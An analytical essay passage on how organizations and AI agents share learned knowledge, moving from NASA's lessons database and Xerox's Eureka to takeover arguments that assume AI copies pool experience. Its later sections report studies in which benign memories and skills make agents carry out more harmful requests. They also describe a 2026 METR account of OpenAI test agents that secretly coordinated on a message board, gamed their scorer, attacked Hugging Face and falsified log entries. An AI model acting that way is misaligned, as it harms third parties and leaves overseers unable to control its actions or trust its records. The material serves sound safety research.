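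Contributions varied widely among NASA centers. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory added between 10 and 15 lessons every year from 2005 to 2010, while the Johnson Space Center, which runs human spaceflight, added six in total. The Kennedy Space Center added only five lessons in the five years before 2010. It added 80 in 2010, but 78 concerned the Space Shuttle, which was about to retire. Funding didn't explain the differences. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of Glenn's money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency.

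NASA had also relaxed its rules. Until 2007 managers had to contribute lessons throughout a project, but after that they could wait until the end. By then the original manager had often moved on, and the team broke up soon after launch. Only 10 of the 28 managers knew they still had to contribute lessons at the end. The inspectors questioned whether the system was worth the $782,000 NASA spent on it in 2011, but NASA's chief engineer called it a worthwhile investment.

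These figures measure use of the database but not its benefit. A single lesson that prevented the loss of a spacecraft would save enough money to run the database for decades, and neither review examined whether that had ever happened. Some managers also shared their lessons at seminars and in technical reports instead, so a lack of database entries doesn't prove that nobody was learning.

### Lotus Notes and Eureka

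In *Learning from Notes* (1992), Wanda Orlikowski studied a large consulting firm that had bought Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions, so that its consultants could draw on one another's expertise. Many of them didn't understand that Notes was meant for collaboration, and treated it like the personal programs they already knew, such as spreadsheets. The firm also gave them little reason to share. Consultants competed for promotion on what they knew, and they had to charge their hours to clients, which they couldn't do for time spent writing for colleagues.

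Xerox did better with Eureka, a database of repair tips developed with its service technicians in the 1990s. Technicians wrote the tips themselves, about faults that the official manuals didn't cover. In *Balancing Act* (2000), Brown and Duguid describe how a technician first worked on a tip with a local expert, after which other technicians and engineers reviewed it, removed duplicates and settled disputes, so readers had good reason to trust the tips. An often-repeated estimate puts the savings at about $100 million, but it is hard to know what repairs would have cost without the system.

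Eureka suited its users better than NASA's database suited its own. Thousands of technicians repaired the same models of copier, so a tip from one of them was likely to help another, and each could see within minutes whether it worked. Many of NASA's managers built spacecraft unlike any other and didn't find out for years whether a decision had been right. The same difference appears among AI agents, where trajectories helped much more with household tasks of a few types than with varied work on websites.

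### Knowing who knows what

Technicians who can't find a tip can still call the person who would know. This is an example of transactive memory, and Kim and colleagues named their shared database after the idea. The psychologist Daniel Wegner described how members of a group pass new information to whoever is responsible for the subject, and ask that person when they need it. A department of ten can then know far more than any one member, as long as everyone has a roughly correct idea of what the others know.

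In 1991, Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested this with 118 people in dating relationships. Each person did a memory task with either their partner or a stranger, and the pairs couldn't talk while they studied the material. Couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide the work as they liked, presumably because partners already knew which subjects each would cover. When the experimenters assigned the subjects, couples did worse than strangers, probably because the assigned division conflicted with the one they were used to.

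NASA's managers relied on transactive memory when they asked colleagues instead of searching the database. Transactive memory works well among people who are near each other but badly over a distance, which fits the fact that the managers knew their own programs in detail but knew little about other centers. In 2002, NASA was funding a directory of its experts to help people find the right colleague anywhere in the agency. The World Bank had gone further. GAO reports that the bank spent about 3% of its administrative budget on sharing knowledge, and part of this went to around 120 groups of employees who worked on the same subject and could ask one another questions.

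### Which barriers AI instances face

AI instances avoid some of the causes that hold back human organizations, but others affect them just as much or more.

Agents have their clearest advantage over people in *motivation*. An instance doesn't compete for promotion, and a note about its own failure can't damage its career. An operator can also require thousands of agents to save what they learned, and they will do it without complaint. But the people who own the agents still have motives to withhold knowledge. A salesperson on commission may not want a colleague's agent to read what their own agent learned about a client. Failures can also go unrecorded because agents tend to give their own wrong answers high grades. And an agent that doesn't open a relevant skill leaves the knowledge unused, just as a manager who dislikes outside ideas does.

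Lack of *absorptive capacity* had the largest weight of the barriers in Szulanski's study, but it nearly disappears between copies of one model. The reader has the same training as the writer, so it knows the same terms and methods. In Liu's text games, replacing the agent caused almost no loss as long as the new one could read the full record. A human recipient may need months of training to understand the same record. The advantage shrinks when the models differ, though skills often help other models too. Because of the shared training, however, a copy is less likely than a colleague with a different background to notice what is wrong with a note.

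*Tacit knowledge* is what people know but can't fully put into words. All copies of a model share what it learned in training, including skills that no manual could describe, whereas a company can't give a new employee thirty years of experience on the first morning. But what an instance learns on the job can reach other instances only as text, so sharing it has the same limits as it does for people. Agents and people also both face causal ambiguity, which means they can't tell which of their actions produced a result. The agent that waited two minutes after starting the ledger database doesn't know whether the wait mattered, and a factory may copy every detail of another's process because it doesn't know which details matter. This is often easier for agents to resolve, because an operator can restart a task from the same point and change one thing, while a company can't rerun last year's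 product launch without the discount.

*Weak relationships* between units cause less trouble for AI in one respect. An agent in Dublin can read a note from Frankfurt as easily as one from its own office, if it has permission, and rivalry between the offices won't make it distrust the note. But it usually can't question the instance that wrote the note, because that instance has finished and its context window no longer exists unless somebody saved it. The successor on the billing software couldn't ask which invoices were wrong. A person would have asked the previous engineer, and the two might have quickly noticed that all eleven included a discount.

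If somebody saved the context, an operator can start a new instance from it and ask the question. A company can't do this with a former employee who doesn't respond. The revived instance never noticed the discounts either, but it still has the list and can look again. Each question requires the model to process the whole context, which is about 67,000 tokens for a trajectory of 50,000 words. The successor also has to know which of many saved sessions to ask, so it needs a directory much like the one NASA wanted. Kim and colleagues' database returns pieces of old runs, but it doesn't let the searching agent question the agents that produced them.

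*Poor search* affects both human organizations and agents. An agent reads much faster than a NASA manager, so it could go through the database in minutes instead of two weeks. If each of the 900 lessons had 300 words, they would total about 360,000 tokens and fit in a large context window. But the experiments that loaded every skill at once showed that fitting in the window isn't enough. When agents searched a collection of 34,000 skills, even their best method found only two-thirds of the right ones. Agents also have only the search to rely on, while a person who searches badly may remember a colleague mentioning the problem.

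*Outdated entries* are probably more dangerous to AI agents than to people. NASA never reviewed its old lessons, and a typical search of an AI store put an outdated fact first about half the time. The two databases may be equally bad, but an employee who has spent a year in the refunds team will probably have heard that the limit changed and will distrust a page that still says €1,000. A new instance has no such history. It also acts immediately on what it reads, and in many places, while NASA's managers mostly didn't use their database. However, software can make agents check an entry every time they use it, as GitHub does with facts about code, and few people would have the patience to do that.

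Staff turnover is a far worse problem for AI agents than for human organizations. In the equations in David and Brachet's study, a company keeps one share of its current employees' experience and a smaller share of the experience of those who have left. Agents without a memory store are like a company whose entire staff leaves at the end of each day. Unlike new paramedics at an ambulance company, the next day's instances have the same general skill as those they replace, but they know nothing about the company, its customers or its software. People can get by with a neglected database because most of what they know is in their heads, whereas agents with a bad store have little other knowledge of the company to rely on.

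AI agents have the advantage in speed. Szulanski cites earlier research in which companies often spent months gathering information before they decided to transfer a practice, and the receiving unit then needed more time to get it working. In MemClaw, a fact that one agent saved was usually available to the others within about three seconds. Most of the remaining delay in company products comes from waiting for people to approve or publish an entry.

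These findings don't provide a numerical comparison between people and AI instances. No published study seems to have measured both passing on what they learned about the same task. The share of NASA managers who found a database useful can't be compared with an agent's success rate on household tasks, and most experiments with agents don't include the colleagues, office politics or years of staff changes that caused trouble at NASA.

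Liu's text games could be adapted to compare people and agents directly. People would play in the same arrangements as the agents. In one group, the same player would play every round. In another, a new player would take over after each round with a 300-character note from the previous one. A third group could also let each new player talk to the previous one for five minutes. The test would show how much of the first player's learning reaches the last one, for people and for agents, and how much of the difference comes from being able to ask questions.

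## What shared stores add to the power of many AI copies

Some arguments that AI systems could overpower humanity assume that copies share what they learn far better than people do. The limits of shared stores weaken these arguments much more than arguments for the same conclusion that don't make this assumption.

### Where the arguments rely on shared experience

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts reproduces the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Under "memory sharing", Bostrom writes that a billion copies of a program could periodically synchronize their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He separately lists two related advantages, which are that software is easy to duplicate and that identical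 copies with a common goal would avoid the conflicts of purpose that slow human groups down. Copies could have both of these advantages without learning anything from one another.

Bostrom adds that direct transfer requires a standard format, which many pairs of AI systems would lack. Text removes that obstacle, but volume is a bigger problem. If a billion copies each wrote one 20-token line an hour, each hour's lines would fill 20,000 context windows of a million tokens each. Every instance might have access to the files, but it could use only the lines it loaded. A text store therefore supports a weaker premise than Bostrom's, namely that any copy can look up some of what the others wrote down.

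Holden Karnofsky doesn't need even that much. His argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes (2022), starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ operations to train, and that one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second to run:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

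The developer could thus use the computing power that trained the model to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argues that this many skilled workers could gather enough money, human allies and weapons to defeat humanity if they coordinated against it. For the sake of argument, he assumes that they would coordinate, and he suggests in a footnote that the AIs could simply email each other.

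The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel relies on shared experience the most. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company run by a central AI that sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. It could do this through written summaries, the internal lists of numbers that models compute with, or direct edits to the weights. Patel expects all the tacit knowledge of millions of copies to survive this perfectly. Memory stores offer only the written summaries, and the experiments with handoff notes and lessons show how much those can lose. However, Patel is only 25% sure of the whole picture, and parts of it, such as copying the company's best AI engineer a thousand times, don't depend on merging experience.

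### Patel's case against written notes

Patel also makes the strongest case against relying on notes, in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay from June 2025. He asks readers to imagine a saxophone student who gets one attempt. When she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those instructions. Patel argues that no student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

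Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but it improved after he showed it how he had rewritten them. It lost that understanding of his style when the session ended, and he doubts that a text summary could preserve it. He expects summaries to work best in programming, where so much of the work is already text, but even there Claude Code often undid an optimization because the summary left out the reason for it.

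The experiments partly support him. His line of students resembles the chain of agents in Liu's text games, which learned less than a single agent but kept more than half of the gain. The saxophone analogy also exaggerates the problem, because each new student is a beginner, while a new instance lacks only what its predecessor learned on the job. That may be a single fact, like the one about the ledger database.

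Patel's writing style is a harder case, since he may not be able to put his preferences into words. An operator could save the paragraphs he rewrote instead of a summary, and in some of the consolidation experiments, records did work better than lessons. But most of those experiments used tasks that a program can score, so they provide little evidence about taste.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that once he has figured out how to make an AI do something, the job is done. This is true of a working script as long as the task stays the same. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objects in a comment on Patel's essay that something other than an inability to learn on the job holds AI back on many useful tasks. Khatri's near misses fit this view, because the coding agents had the facts they needed and still made design errors.

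Patel doesn't reject Bostrom's premise. He expects that once models can learn on the job as people do, their copies will pool what they learn, and one AI will in effect learn every job in the world. He thinks this AI might soon become superintelligent even without better algorithms. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn this well by 2032. If he is right, copies could eventually share far more than results from today's text stores suggest.

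### Unsafe behavior from harmless experience

A store can change which requests agents carry out, as well as add to their abilities. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing, then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests. With them in its context window, it refused 54.4%, although its weights were the same. The share of attacks that succeeded rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the agent often failed to produce what was asked even when it didn't refuse.

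Agents can also learn a shortcut that earns good ratings but harms the business. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a customer service agent's memory shows that refunds lead to positive feedback, and the agent starts offering refunds nobody requested. At the billing company, a shared store would pass this habit to every agent on Ana's team. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 similar cases, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the user or the company. The invented memories made the shortcut easy to spot, so this figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one would arise.

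In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, using memories built only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded with ReasoningBank.

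| Model | No stored experience | Experience from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories matters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to a bias toward action, because a store of completed tasks has many examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. Retrieving more entries made the problem worse. When the store also included examples of refusing harmful tasks, agents behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests.

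Some of the rise reflects ability more than willingness. The researchers read through cases in which an agent's behavior had changed from safe to unsafe. On the household benchmark, 18% to 39% of these changes, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memory helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents had seemed cautious earlier because they were failing at the harmful task.

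Skills have a similar effect. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models skills for legitimate tasks. On average, the models' accuracy on harmless tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points, and so did the share of harmful requests on which they took an unsafe action. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone. With general instructions for using household objects, it recognized the danger and turned the microwave on anyway. Skills written by human experts also increased unsafe actions, by 12.7 points.

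Skills raised the rate of unsafe actions only when they were relevant to the request. The average rate was 43.1% with no skills, 43.4% with skills picked at random from the same library, and 53.4% with relevant ones. Better search would therefore help agents find the right procedure for harmful work as well as ordinary work. Refining the skills for 100 rounds with feedback from harmless tasks raised accuracy by a further 9.6 points and the rate of unsafe actions by 4.9.

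With one model, Qwen3-30B, storing the same experience as skills rather than trajectories led to more unsafe actions, by 6 to 16 points on the three benchmarks. Agents may follow a skill's instructions more readily than a record of past work, but skills and trajectories also differ in length and wording, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

### What people can read and delete

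Text has a large safety advantage over averaged weights because people can read and delete single entries, whereas nobody can read in the weights what a model learned on a given day. In the table above, agents without the stored experience behaved much as they had at the start, which suggests that deleting entries can also undo the harm.

But reading the entries in these studies would not have revealed the problem, because each entry described a legitimate task. A reviewer at the billing company would rightly approve a clear procedure for issuing refunds. Finding the problem requires sending harmful requests to two agents, one with the library installed and one without, and comparing their behavior.

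A company can also check what agents are about to do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues added a checker that reviewed each proposed action and ended the run if it judged the action unsafe. With skills installed, the checker cut Qwen3-30B's rate of unsafe actions from 87% to 44% on household tasks, from 31% to 7% on tasks with online tools, and from 66% to 20% on computer tasks. It also blocked some legitimate work, lowering accuracy by 6 points on average, but the agent still did better on harmless tasks than it had without skills or the checker.

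The richer channels that Patel imagines would lose much of this advantage. If copies exchanged internal representations, they might lose less tacit knowledge, but people could no longer read what passed between them. In a comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt says he thinks that learning on the job might come from models that reason in such representations, and warns that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

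### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a shared store that nobody had authorized. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model, which made them close to the identical copies in Bostrom's argument.

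The agents most active on the board typically had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. Within four hours, agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Later, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and a second confirmed it. Over the following hours, the share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

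About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself to the agent that had started it. They had the same task, but the new agent had a much larger budget left. The older agent sent a file with its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent saw from the file that it could skip an inspection the older one had already made, and went on to coordinate the work of hundreds of others.

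Other ideas took much longer to catch on. One agent set up a personal mailbox to keep its messages separate from the crowded main board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented the same thing independently. The first clear case of copying the investigators found came roughly 13 hours after the first mailbox, although the idea had been on the board all that time, where agents with nearly identical training could see it.

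Mistakes spread too. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. They got this idea from a research paper about the test and passed it on to newcomers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. Some agents also predicted from very little data when their working environments would reset, and persuaded others to rush their plans.

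METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments were possible only because agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This supports Bostrom's point about common goals as much as his point about memory, although one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. The agents also overwrote one another's work and argued over who was in charge of what. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and the investigators couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

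Because the agents communicated in text, the investigators could trace many discoveries from the agent that made them to the agents that used them. But they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computation in six days. Those agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but they show that a log is reliable only if the agents can't change it.

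Deleting the text solved the problem only briefly. On July 6, OpenAI erased an earlier board that agents had used in June. New runs began on the evening of July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. The new agents couldn't read what their predecessors had written, so their readiness to seek out and help other agents must have come from the model or the test itself.
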